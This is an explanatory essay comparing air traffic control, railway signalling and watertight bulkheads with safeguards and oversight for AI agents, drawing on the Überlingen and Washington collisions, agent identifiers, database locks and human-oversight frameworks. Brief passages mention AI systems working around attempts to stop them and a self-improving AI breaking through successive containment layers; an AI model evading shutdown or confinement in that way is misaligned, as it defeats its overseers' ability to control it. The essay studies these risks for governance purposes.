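# Air traffic control, railway signalling and watertight bulkheads as models for AI safety and governance

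## Why AI governance borrows from transport safety

People who design rules and safeguards for artificial intelligence (AI) use air traffic control, railway signalling and watertight bulkheads as models, largely because AI systems have moved from producing text to taking actions. An AI agent, a system that acts through tools, accounts or other software, can delete files or move money, and one company may run hundreds of them at once. Transport engineers and operators have had a long time to learn how to keep powerful vehicles from hurting people.

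Air traffic controllers enforce separation, a minimum distance between aircraft. Away from airports it is typically five nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet in height. Each controller watches one portion of the sky, mostly by radar. Pilots fly the aircraft, but the controller tells them by radio what height, heading and speed to use. The controller looks ahead for pairs of aircraft whose paths will bring them closer than the minimum, and redirects one of them early.

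A train takes so long to stop that its driver often cannot see far enough ahead to brake in time. Railways therefore divide the line into blocks, stretches that only one train may occupy at a time, with a signal at the entrance to each. The signal stays red until the block ahead is known to be clear. At junctions, an interlocking prevents anyone from setting the signals and points (the movable rails that send a train one way or the other) for two conflicting movements. Interlockings were once frames of mechanical levers and are now often software.

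A bulkhead is an upright wall inside a ship's hull. Several of them divide the hull into compartments, so that water coming through a hole fills only one compartment. The ship sits lower in the water but still floats. Bulkheads limit the damage from a collision but do not prevent one.

### Layers, holes and safe states

Ships rely on lookouts, pumps and lifeboats as well as bulkheads. In this approach, which engineers call layered safety or defence in depth, several safeguards are arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Each safeguard, or layer, can be an institution (such as the licensing of ships' officers) or a piece of equipment. The approach is attractive because no single layer has to be perfect. If layers fail independently, all of them failing together is much rarer than any one failing.

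The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that AI developers were adopting the same idea, also called defence in depth, to limit the damage when one safeguard fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual combination as a model trained to refuse harmful requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, and further monitors on content. It also reports that attackers still get past these safeguards at a high rate.

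The standard picture of layered safety is the Swiss cheese model, developed by the British psychologist James Reason. Each layer is a slice of cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. For example, a train driver passes a red signal when the warning equipment in the cab is out of order and another train is crossing ahead. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) recounts that the model took about ten years and several versions to reach its familiar form, and that Reason's colleague John Wreathall directly influenced it. It then spread so widely that the safety expert Ronald Westrum, in testimony quoted in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, remembered six conference speakers in a row showing cheese diagrams. The 2026 AI report also includes a cheese diagram, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* shows.

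The Swiss cheese picture can mislead because the holes often don't move independently. A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several layers at once. For example, a four-engine airliner can fly after losing one engine, but a single cloud of volcanic ash can stop all four. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from a US health agency, notes that the holes in hospital safeguards line up "distressingly commonly", and more often than they would if they were independent. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, recommends that safeguards draw on partly independent observations, models and authority. Otherwise, one corrupted sensor or bad component could defeat every layer.

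Engineers call a device fail-safe when a fault in it leads to a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. The standard example is a train stopped at a red signal. Railway News' *Railway Interlocking Systems Explained* lists power loss, a broken wire and a software fault among the failures that an interlocking has to handle safely, which in practice means turning signals red and stopping trains. This only works when the system can reach a safe state quickly. An airliner at cruising height has to land first, so a controller whose radar screen goes blank cannot simply order every aircraft to stop. Similarly, halting an AI agent halfway through moving a set of customer records may not leave the system in a safe state.

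### Who uses which comparison

AI safety is often compared with aviation, but most comparisons concern aviation's institutions rather than air traffic control. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that the risks AI safety researchers study closely resemble those in aviation and nuclear power. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses civil aviation's compulsory incident reporting as one model for how companies might share what they learn about AI systems, and *Beyond Training* (2026) also draws on this reporting system. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) examines the certification of aircraft software and concludes that aviation's requirements can carry over to the documents that specify how an AI system should behave, but not to the system itself.

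Air traffic control appears as a model for AI mostly in the marketing of business software. Airia's *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Need a Traffic Controller* likens two agents overwriting the same customer record to a mid-air collision. The analyst firm Forrester uses "agent control tower" as a name for a class of product in *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market*. Cox (2026), in *The Control Tower Fallacy*, objects that such towers mostly show what agents are doing: "Visibility is a precondition for governance. It is not governance itself." The objection is fair, though it also comes from a vendor's paper. These texts show that people use the comparison, but they give no evidence that the method works for AI. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) uses it more carefully, drawing on observations of British controllers and interviews with them to find out how they come to trust one another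 and their tools. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) belongs to a separate line of work, which uses AI to control aircraft and does not treat air traffic control as a model for AI.

Writing on AI governance sometimes mentions railways in passing but rarely discusses them at length. In 2023 Microsoft proposed "safety brakes" for AI that runs critical infrastructure, and in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023) it compared them to the brakes on elevators, school buses and high-speed trains. Parsons, Rivett and Anderson (2023), in *What the first 100 years of the railways can teach us*, drew lessons from early British railways for self-driving road vehicles. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for approving the actions of AI agents, credits Japanese railways as an inspiration, but it borrows the ticket gate and the bullet train's tilting suspension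 rather than the signals, and it states that no safety guarantee carries over. The fullest treatment is *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of who may halt a running system, for which the law professor Perez consulted railway rule books from 1898 and 1933. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) draws on road traffic instead, likening the training of an AI agent to driver training and the shared systems around agents to traffic lights and roundabouts.

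The bulkhead model came to AI governance through software engineering. Michael Nygard's book *Release It!*, first published in 2007, used the ship's bulkhead as a pattern for computer systems. O'Reilly's *Bulkheads*, an extract from the second edition, describes the principle as "damage containment" and gives the example of four independent servers, where a hardware failure in one leaves the other three running. A blog post, *Bulkheads* (2009), made the same case with a diagram of the *Titanic*, which sank despite its bulkheads. The pattern is now standard enough that Microsoft documents it for users of its cloud service in *Bulkhead pattern*.

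The bulkhead pattern probably passed from software engineering into AI, although the evidence is clearer for a related pattern, the circuit breaker. This is a software switch that cuts off a component after repeated failures and sends the rest of the system a prepared fallback. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), a catalogue based on 150 incidents, cites Nygard for the pattern and sets the threshold at five failures in 30 seconds. In tests with deliberately injected faults, the breaker cut the average spread of a failure from 3.8 components to 0.4. The word "bulkhead" is less common in writing on AI. Delegation Risk Framework's *Structural Patterns* lists "Bulkhead Isolation" as a way to structure delegated work, but most authors express the shipbuilder's idea as limiting the "blast radius", meaning everything that one fault or one compromised component can affect. *A Two-Dimensional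 Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "blast radius control" as a set of nested limits around an agent, from a sealed-off process at the centre to a spending cap at the edge. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the engineering question about agents as "how to cap the blast radius".

### What researchers take from an analogy

The transport analogies have no literature review comparable to the one for the nuclear analogy, which is older and more heavily used. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The works fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

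Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons usually list differences. Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy, and software, unlike uranium, is not a physical material that inspectors can track. Hatz's main finding is that these objections often don't apply, because most authors are not looking for a template to copy. Some borrow concepts, such as mutual assured destruction, which became "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal that rival states deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Others draw warnings from nuclear history. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under international control, and one of the reviewed studies concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A plan for AI that locks in one country's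 lead could be rejected for the same reason. Still others use the history to widen the range of proposals that people will discuss seriously, since governments did once consider giving up a monopoly on the bomb. Differences between the two fields can even be useful to those looking for warnings, who can learn from why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

The review probably makes the analogy look somewhat better than it is, because Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case. A writer who examined the comparison, found nothing useful in it and stopped there would not appear among the 43. The reviewed authors also point to other limits, above all that history happened only once, so nobody can see how it would have gone otherwise.

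The studies in the review closest to transport are those on domestic safety regulation, which often discuss nuclear power alongside civil aviation. Hatz calls this group "quite optimistic" about building on proven frameworks. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), which includes Britain's aviation and rail regulators among its examples, is more cautious. It argues that AI has no perfect analogue, though other sectors can still inform its regulation.

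Hatz's defence only partly covers the transport analogies. A concept or warning borrowed from transport can remain useful even if AI differs a good deal from transport, but a borrowed mechanism cannot. For example, a gate that withholds permission from an AI agent until the way is clear is useful only if something can establish that the way is clear.

### Four conditions

These transport systems work because designers can list the dangerous states in advance, people or instruments can measure the current state, the operator can enforce the rules on every participant, and the hazard does not adapt to the safeguard. Each of these conditions is doubtful for AI, though some are more doubtful than others.

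Dangerous states are easiest to list for railways. *Why does it fail?* (2026), a paper on checking software by mathematical proof, uses a small railway layout as its example and defines when a signal may show green. Among other conditions, the route must be reserved for the train and its points must be in the correct position. A computer can check an interlocking against a definition this short. Lecture slides from the University of Warwick describe the history of railways as "circumscription", a gradual narrowing that ended in a closed world, protected against foreseeable disturbances. Parts of an AI system can be specified in the same way. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, fixing the format of the data that components pass to each other eliminated 92% of integration failures. The agent's conduct as a whole is harder to define because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous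 in combination, as *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, experts also disagree more about what to measure in an AI system than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

Even a complete list of dangers is useless to an operator who cannot tell what state the system is in. In 1861, one train ran into another in the Clayton Tunnel in the south of England and killed 23 people, which Parsons and colleagues attribute to confusion over signalling. Air traffic controllers now have radar, and railway signalling equipment detects trains on the line. Failures in AI systems are harder to detect because they tend to look like successes. *Compound AI System Reliability* reports that most of them return the code that web software uses to indicate success, even though the content has got worse. In the same paper, automatic quality checks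 between components caught 73% of the silent failures that would otherwise have reached users, which is a real gain but too low a detection rate for a railway to operate with.

The law requires pilots to get permission before entering airspace where controllers separate the traffic, and a train physically cannot leave its rails to go round a signal. An AI developer can impose rules on agents that run on its own servers, but it has far less control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there are fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard or monitor such models. One partial answer, from *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, is to certify agents and warn others against dealing with uncertified ones, much as browsers flag websites without a secure connection. This puts pressure on those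 outside the system but does not force them to join.

The last condition usually goes unstated in transport because it is so obvious that floodwater doesn't adapt to bulkheads. Hijackers and saboteurs can adapt, but transport relies mostly on locks, guards and police to stop them, not on signals. The Swiss cheese model makes the same assumption: its holes open and close at random, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that it directs attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". But people deliberately probe AI safeguards for weaknesses, and, as Perez stresses, a sufficiently capable system may itself work around an attempt to stop it. *The map of “Levels of defence” in AI safety*, a forum post that borrows its layers from nuclear engineering, concludes that nearly all the protection lies in giving the AI the right aims to begin with, because a self-improving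 system would gain power with each later layer it broke. The numbers attached to the map are its author's personal guesses. When a commenter objected that nobody had shown why confining an AI must almost always fail, the author conceded that the doubts about confinement might be overstated, and that it could work as a local, one-time measure, though not for millions of AIs over decades.

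## Air traffic control: keeping aircraft, and AI agents, apart

Aviation keeps aircraft apart with layers of safeguards, some acting months before a flight and others in the last seconds before a potential collision.

Airspace designers first lay out routes and assign heights to them, so that aircraft on the published routes mostly don't meet. The airline then files a flight plan, in which it declares where the aircraft will go, how high and how fast. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reproduces the plan of a cargo flight from Bergamo to Brussels. The plan gives a speed of 463 knots, a cruising height of 36,000 feet, a string of waypoints, Cologne as the alternative airport, and code letters for the navigation equipment on board.

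Flight plans alone would let too many aircraft reach one runway in the same half hour. Flow managers prevent this by holding aircraft on the ground or by metering, which means assigning each arrival a time to reach a fixed point. Metering mainly protects controllers from having to track too many aircraft at once.

The minimum distance a controller must keep between aircraft depends on how well the controller can track them. With radar, the usual horizontal minimum is five nautical miles, and good coverage can reduce it to three, according to IVAO's *IFR separation with radar*, a training page for flight simulation. The usual vertical minimum of 1,000 feet also applies where airliners cruise, as the title of the *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) indicates. The manual is published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency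 that sets aviation's common rules. Over the oceans, where radar doesn't reach, the horizontal minima are much longer. ICAO's *performance based separation* lists minima of 30 and 50 nautical miles, which apply only to pairs of aircraft with good enough communication and position-reporting equipment.

Two airliners flying head-on at 465 knots each would close a five-mile gap in about 19 seconds, so controllers have to spot conflicts minutes ahead.

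Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in case a controller misses a potential collision. It works without help from the ground, sending out radio queries that the transponders on nearby aircraft answer automatically. When another aircraft comes close, the crew hears a traffic advisory, "traffic, traffic", and starts looking for it. If the two keep converging, a resolution advisory follows, such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both units pick the same direction, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

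The pilot's own lookout is the last layer, and a weak one. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, cites modelling of two aircraft closing at 120 knots in daylight, in which the chance that a pilot has spotted the other aircraft reaches 85% only 12 seconds before impact. The other aircraft is hard to spot because on a collision course it barely moves across the windscreen, and peripheral vision is better at catching movement than detail.

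ICAO bases these distances on a target level of safety. *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application* gives the target for mid-air collisions en route as 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour per dimension. That allows one fatal accident in 200 million flight hours from loss of separation in each dimension (sideways, along the track and in height). Planners may reduce the distances to fit more aircraft into the same airspace, as long as the calculated risk stays below the target.

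Collisions are too rare to show from year to year whether the target is being met, so air traffic services count losses of separation instead. *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from the services' trade body CANSO, warns that these counts are becoming less useful as a sign that risk is under control. They measure whether people kept to the separation rule, which is not quite the same as whether aircraft nearly collided.

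### What each aircraft has to supply

None of this works unless aircraft cooperate. Each one has to supply an identity, a position, a declared intention and obedience.

Controllers must first identify an aircraft before they can instruct it. When the Bergamo flight called Zurich, the controller assigned it the transponder code 7524, which linked the dot on the radar screen to a flight plan and a crew. *Section 5. Radar Separation*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets controllers use radar separation between aircraft they have identified. If one of the two aircraft is unidentified, extra conditions apply, including that the radar must be good enough to show echoes from aircraft that send no transponder reply.

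Radar finds an aircraft's position on the map, but its height comes from the aircraft's own instruments, so an altimeter error becomes an error in vertical separation. Controllers learn what the pilot intends to do from the flight plan and the latest radio exchange. Pilots obey controllers because of law and training, since nothing physically stops a pilot from turning the wrong way.

### Überlingen, 2002

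On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo flight from Bergamo and a Tupolev 154 taking 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Zurich air traffic control was responsible for both. Only one controller was at work, because his employer had for years tolerated the other leaving to rest on quiet nights.

Both crews received a traffic advisory 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the controller, who had noticed the conflict too late to restore separation, told the Tupolev crew to descend. He was still speaking when TCAS issued its own orders, "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and said the other aircraft was on their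 right, when it was on their left. Both crews descended, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had followed the same source of orders. TCAS would have had one aircraft climb and the other descend, while the controller's instructions would have kept the Boeing level as the Tupolev passed below. The controller's equipment did not show him the TCAS orders, and the Boeing crew reported theirs by radio only 13 seconds before impact.

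BFU found the rules on TCAS "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". MiGFlug's *Überlingen* recounts that a pilot's guide called the system a back-up to air traffic control. A crew could fairly read that as putting the controller first. *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes an earlier warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people aboard received contradictory orders and missed each other by 35 feet. ICAO did not rule until November 2003 that a TCAS resolution advisory takes precedence over the controller's instructions.

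### Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Nearly every safety layer was weak before the aircraft took off, whereas at Überlingen two layers had contradicted each other. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its list of causes with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach.

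A helicopter flying over the east bank of the Potomac at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner descending to runway 33. Homendy, who chairs the board, reports that the FAA had not designed the routes to separate helicopters from airliners, though three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed otherwise. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, which was within permitted tolerances, so the crew believed they were below the maximum when the collision happened at about 278 feet. About half of the 523 helicopter flights investigators examined on that stretch exceeded its height limit.

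Flow management was also failing. The regional control centre had a metering system for at least ten years but never switched it on. Arrivals were supposed to reach the airport's tower four miles apart, but about 40% of the time they were closer. Controllers made room by asking some crews to land on runway 33 instead, which sent them across the helicopter route. The airliner's crew had accepted such a request.

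Radar separation would have required the two aircraft to stay at least one and a half miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. But a controller may make a pilot who reports seeing the other aircraft responsible for avoiding it, and then no minimum distance applies. Controllers at this airport did this routinely because it kept traffic moving. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported the airliner in sight when it was about 6.5 nautical miles away and appeared as one of several lights close together. Investigators concluded that he was probably looking at a different aircraft.

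Radio messages then failed to correct him. Interference removed the word "circling" from the controller's description of the airliner's approach. About 17 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction. By then a conflict alert had sounded in the tower. Controllers there heard such alerts often, and earlier research had estimated that 81–87% of them are nuisance alerts.

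TCAS, the airliner's collision-avoidance system, gave the crew a traffic advisory 19 seconds before impact but no order to climb, because its designers had suppressed such orders below 900 feet to avoid false alarms near runways. The crew saw the helicopter about one second before the collision. In a simulation of the accident with a newer system, allowing orders down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%.

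In effect, the airport relied mainly on the weakest layer, a pilot looking out of the window, to keep helicopters and airliners apart. Evidence of the risk had been available for years. Between 2018 and early 2025, helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of an airliner 348 times. An automatic screening system produced 874 reports of possible risk near the airport in about three years, but FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near-collision, largely because they were checking whether anyone had broken a rule. This supports CANSO's complaint about counting losses of separation, because when pilots separate themselves by eye, there is no minimum distance to break and therefore no loss to count.

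### Identifiers, registries and logs for AI agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes IDs for AI agents, which it compares to aircraft tail numbers. Each ID would identify one instance of an agent, meaning one running copy with its own history, memory and tools. The ID could carry certificates, for example about how much human review the agent gets. It could also link to a legally responsible person or company, as a number plate does, with the name available only to those entitled to ask for it.

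Existing identifiers only partly track AI agents. A login token shows which account acted on one website but doesn't identify the agent on other sites, and internet addresses change and can be shared by several users at once. An ID that worked everywhere would let investigators trace a harmful task to the agent that had split it among sub-agents. Operators could also halt one misbehaving agent without halting the rest.

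The proposal goes further with "agent channels", which are separate entrances to an online service for agents only. These resemble controlled airspace. The service could require an ID at the entrance, and could close it if self-copying malicious text were spreading from agent to agent, while human customers carried on using the service. To attract agents, the service might offer them higher usage limits there. The January 2025 paper called agent channels possibly time-sensitive, because agents might soon cope with websites built for people and would then have less reason to use a separate entrance.

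These are untested designs and research questions, and the paper describes their weaknesses. An ID is useful only if others recognise it, and it can be stolen. Certificates can be worse than none if the certifier is careless. The company TrustARC certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without.

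Universal registration may also never come, and *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers a way to trace an agent without it. An investigating authority places "canaries", distinctive pieces of content, in the agent's path so that the vendor can trace the agent to its owner. Simple canaries made of particular words were detected almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide. For owners who are, the paper uses canaries that depend on meaning and survive paraphrase, so that filtering them out also makes the agent worse at its task. This is a bit like radar, which picks up an aircraft's echo whether or not its transponder is on. Unlike radar, though, the method needs a vendor's help, so it doesn't work when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

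Activity logs are the most common substitute for radar. Cox says their usual defect is that agents work under a generic system credential, a kind of master key, so the log identifies the software but not the person who directed it. Cox recommends passing that person's identity to every system the agent touches, along with only that person's permissions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, describes two more problems. One agent's work may run through several companies, each holding part of the log, and a log detailed enough to explain a medical agent's mistake will also contain the patient's private information.

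Cox objects to "control towers" because seeing agents is not the same as governing them. This applies to products that only monitor agents, but less well to real controllers, who give orders. The Washington collision still supports the general point, because the helicopter's position was on the controller's radar display when it hit the airliner. Airia uses the comparison more fully, for software that registers agents, locks shared data, sequences tasks and shuts down runaway agents.

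### Two agents and one customer record

Suppose a shop has a support agent and a risk agent. A customer's record holds her address and a credit limit of £5,000. The support agent reads the record because she has moved. A second later, the risk agent reads it because she has missed a payment. The support agent saves the record with the new address. The risk agent then saves its own version, with the limit cut to £1,000 and the old address. This overwrites the new address, and neither agent gets an error message.

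Database engineers call this a lost update and have long had remedies for it. One is a lock, which reserves the record for one agent until it has finished. This is more like a railway block than like separation in the air. Another is a version number. Each agent sends back the number it read along with its change, and the database rejects the change if someone else has saved the record in the meantime. This check acts at the last moment, as TCAS does.

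Neither remedy measures distance, and it is hard to say what distance would mean here. A controller can watch the gap between two aircraft close from eleven miles to eight to six, but two agents are either changing the same record or they aren't, and the whole event may take less than a second. Degrees of closeness, such as the same field, the same record or the same customer, wouldn't track the danger very well. Two agents can add notes to one record without doing any harm. But the support agent might pay the customer a £900 refund while the risk agent freezes her account on suspicion of fraud. If they are writing to different databases, every lock and version check will pass, and the shop will have paid a suspected fraudster.

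The deepest difference between the two cases seems to be that whoever separates agents has to know what their actions mean. A controller doesn't need to know why an aircraft is going to Brussels, because all aircraft share the same three dimensions and any two of them can be compared. If each agent had to announce "refund" or "freeze" before acting, software could hold one back, but only if somebody had already listed refunds and freezes as a conflicting pair. A target level of safety would be just as hard to set. The shop could count lost updates per million changes, but that count would not reveal the refund problem, much as counts of broken rules did not reveal the danger at Washington.

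Within one company, the database or a coordinating program can issue the clearance. Unlike a controller, who can only tell a pilot to turn, it can also refuse to carry out a change. Coordination between companies is harder. As the Tupolev passed from Vienna to Munich to Zurich on its last flight, its crew knew at each stage which unit to obey. But a purchase that involves a bank, a shop and a delivery firm has three sets of records and three owners, none of whom can order the others' agents to wait.

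If AI agents get clearance from several sources, they can also face the kind of conflicting orders that led to the Überlingen collision. Airia describes an agent that updates a system, a monitoring agent that flags the update as suspicious, and a repair agent that reverses it, after which the original agent tries again. ICAO's remedy of deciding beforehand which order takes precedence should carry over well. It takes little effort and doesn't depend on any notion of distance.

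The lock still works when an agent has no identifier, because the database can number each connection without knowing who is behind it. But if the log shows only a shared account, nobody can find the agent's other changes afterwards, and the shop can't stop the agent without cutting off every other program on that account. The shop could refuse unidentified agents, but an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer, and tests meant to tell people from software are unreliable.

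Copying is an even harder problem. A tail number identifies one aircraft, which nobody can duplicate in flight, but an operator can start ten copies of the risk agent in seconds, all with the same memory and login. If they share an identifier, the log shows one agent doing ten things at once, and a program that grants locks by identifier would let all ten in. Giving each running copy its own ID, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes, solves this for copies that the operator starts openly, but not for a thief's copy made with the secret key that proves the agent's identity.

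A broken solder joint made the Washington helicopter's transponder send the wrong address, which did no harm because no other aircraft in the area was using that address. Homendy described the probability of such an overlap as very low. Overlaps would be common among AI agents, since people usually start copies of an agent to share a job. Copies also tend to react alike. Two TCAS units can break a tie by comparing addresses, but if two copies with the same identifier are both refused access to a record, they may wait for the same length of time and then conflict again.

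## Human controllers as a pattern for human oversight

Locks and version numbers can stop two AI agents from overwriting each other's work, but they can't stop an agent from issuing a refund it shouldn't. The usual proposal is to have a person supervise the agent. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, complain that neither the Act nor the guidance drafted for it clearly defines what that oversight requires.

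Air traffic controllers are an attractive model for people who supervise AI agents, because they direct fast, dangerous machines that other people operate and very rarely let two of them collide. But controllers work under conditions that their employers and regulators have built up over decades, and people who supervise AI agents usually have few of these.

### What makes the controller's job possible

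Air traffic services divide the sky into sectors, each small enough for one team to follow. In a busy sector, one controller talks to the pilots while a second arranges with controllers in neighbouring sectors how aircraft will enter and leave. A supervisor monitors each team's workload, splits a sector when it gets too busy and merges neighbouring ones when traffic is light. Staffing can still fall too low, as it did at Zurich in 2002.

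Flow managers delay flights to keep each sector within a limit on how many aircraft may enter it in a given period. A controller in a neighbouring sector also normally needs the receiving controller's agreement before sending an aircraft across the boundary. An overloaded controller can refuse, and the neighbour then has to slow the aircraft, turn it or put it in a holding pattern.

Controllers follow a fixed procedure to hand over aircraft. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, describe how controllers in adjoining sectors agree on where to hand over an aircraft and at what height. If the aircraft can't reach that height by then, the first controller has to renegotiate in good time. Controllers and pilots use standard phrases from a published manual, and pilots repeat instructions back so the controller can catch a mishearing.

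Controllers must also be licensed. Trainees at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, begin with a five-month course. They study law, weather and aircraft performance, and work through about 30 simulator exercises in which someone plays the pilots over the radio. Later they train on real traffic. They may work alone only on the sectors for which they have qualified, so a good controller from Scotland can't just take over a sector near London.

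Approval of an AI system is seldom tied so closely to one place and one kind of work, although the reason for doing so also applies to AI. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that a passenger can take the wheel in heavy rain. If the operator starts using the car to take children to school, the plan no longer works, even though the car has not changed.

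### Who watches the controller

Controllers are supervised, and so is their software. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses air traffic control as a worked example for a general framework of human oversight, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. In the example, the task is to move aircraft safely and without delay. AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict each aircraft's path, warn of collisions and recommend ways to avoid them. The framework places three layers of oversight around this task.

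The real-time layer consists of the controllers and their supervisors. Controllers compare the software's output with radar, flight strips (slips that record each flight's instructions) and their sense of what aircraft normally do. They can accept a recommendation, change it, override it, check it with a pilot or colleague, or switch off the function and work by hand. Gaube and colleagues count each of these decisions as oversight, so oversight happens continuously rather than at a separate checkpoint. They say the layer can fail when controllers have too much work or when it is unclear whether the controller or the supervisor was supposed to act.

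In the systemic layer, experienced controllers, safety engineers and software developers look for patterns across many flights. They need logs of the recommendations controllers rejected and of the intermediate steps behind a prediction, such as the wind estimate, so they can trace why the prediction was wrong. They can then retrain the model or redesign the screen. According to Gaube and colleagues, a change often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before anyone uses it on real traffic.

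Auditors and compliance officers make up the third layer, which is separate from running the traffic. They check whether the organisation is following the rules, and they can demand evidence or suspend a system or a person.

A company that appoints one employee to approve an agent's actions has filled only the first of these layers. If the employee rejects the same kind of mistaken refund every day, the agent will keep proposing it unless somebody else collects those rejections and has the authority to change the agent. Adding people doesn't automatically help. When Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to an AI system for hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

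Some of the co-authors filled in the air traffic example as an illustration, without studying a working control room, and it seems to go beyond current practice. Carvell and colleagues, most of whom work for NATS, write that today's tools predict flight paths and point out conflicts but don't suggest how to resolve them. The example is better evidence of how much organisation oversight needs than of how well controllers oversee AI.

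### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood would call much of the controller's work control rather than oversight. In their terms, control is operational work that people or machines do before or during an event to prevent a failure. Oversight either comes after the event or belongs to management and policy, and is meant to detect failures, repair the damage and give people reasons to be more careful. They take this distinction partly from research on company boards, which defines control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as watching what others do without doing it oneself.

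The line is blurrier than these definitions suggest, because they also describe "active oversight", in which a person watches a system as it runs and intervenes. But intervening requires some means of control. A reviewer who can see an agent's payments but can't block them may find a mistake and still not prevent it.

By these definitions, an air traffic controller exercises control, because the controller tells a pilot to turn before anything has gone wrong and chooses the new heading rather than only vetoing a bad one. A supervisor who splits an overloaded sector is closer to exercising active oversight. Accident investigators exercise passive oversight, which comes too late to help the people on board but may protect later passengers.

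Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" for all of this, and so do many rules on AI. Even if the people writing such a rule have a controller in mind, a company could claim to have human oversight because somebody reads the agent's log once a week. Manheim and Homewood want companies to state which risk each method addresses, what the people involved do, under what conditions it works and how it can fail, none of which is clear from the phrase "human in the loop".

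### An AI takes the trainee's test

An AI that directs aircraft could sit the same examination that people must pass before they do that work. Carvell and colleagues tried this with the test at the end of the five-month NATS course. They rebuilt the exercises in a computer model of British air traffic control and had college instructors judge two AI agents.

Hawk follows a decision tree of rules and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm, so neither agent is a language model. Hawk's developers wrote its rules after interviewing controllers and studying training materials. Falcon plans a path for each aircraft and keeps adjusting it with the algorithm to find a safe and efficient route.

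The course grades trainees on six competencies. After 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers kept four: safety, controlling (giving effective instructions), planning and coordination. They left out communication, because the agents send instructions straight to the simulator instead of speaking on the radio, and human factors, which includes resilience after a mistake. They also simplified coordination by fixing the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so an agent had to deliver each aircraft at the agreed height but never had to negotiate. They excluded aircraft without a working transponder too.

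Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises withheld from its developers. Instructors wrote a report on each run and graded every competency on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then used all of an agent's reports to mark each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. Hawk's assessor complained that it missed agreed heights and made short-term plans. The developers changed Hawk's rules so that it detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August 2025, Hawk was satisfactory in controlling, planning and coordination, but still not in safety.

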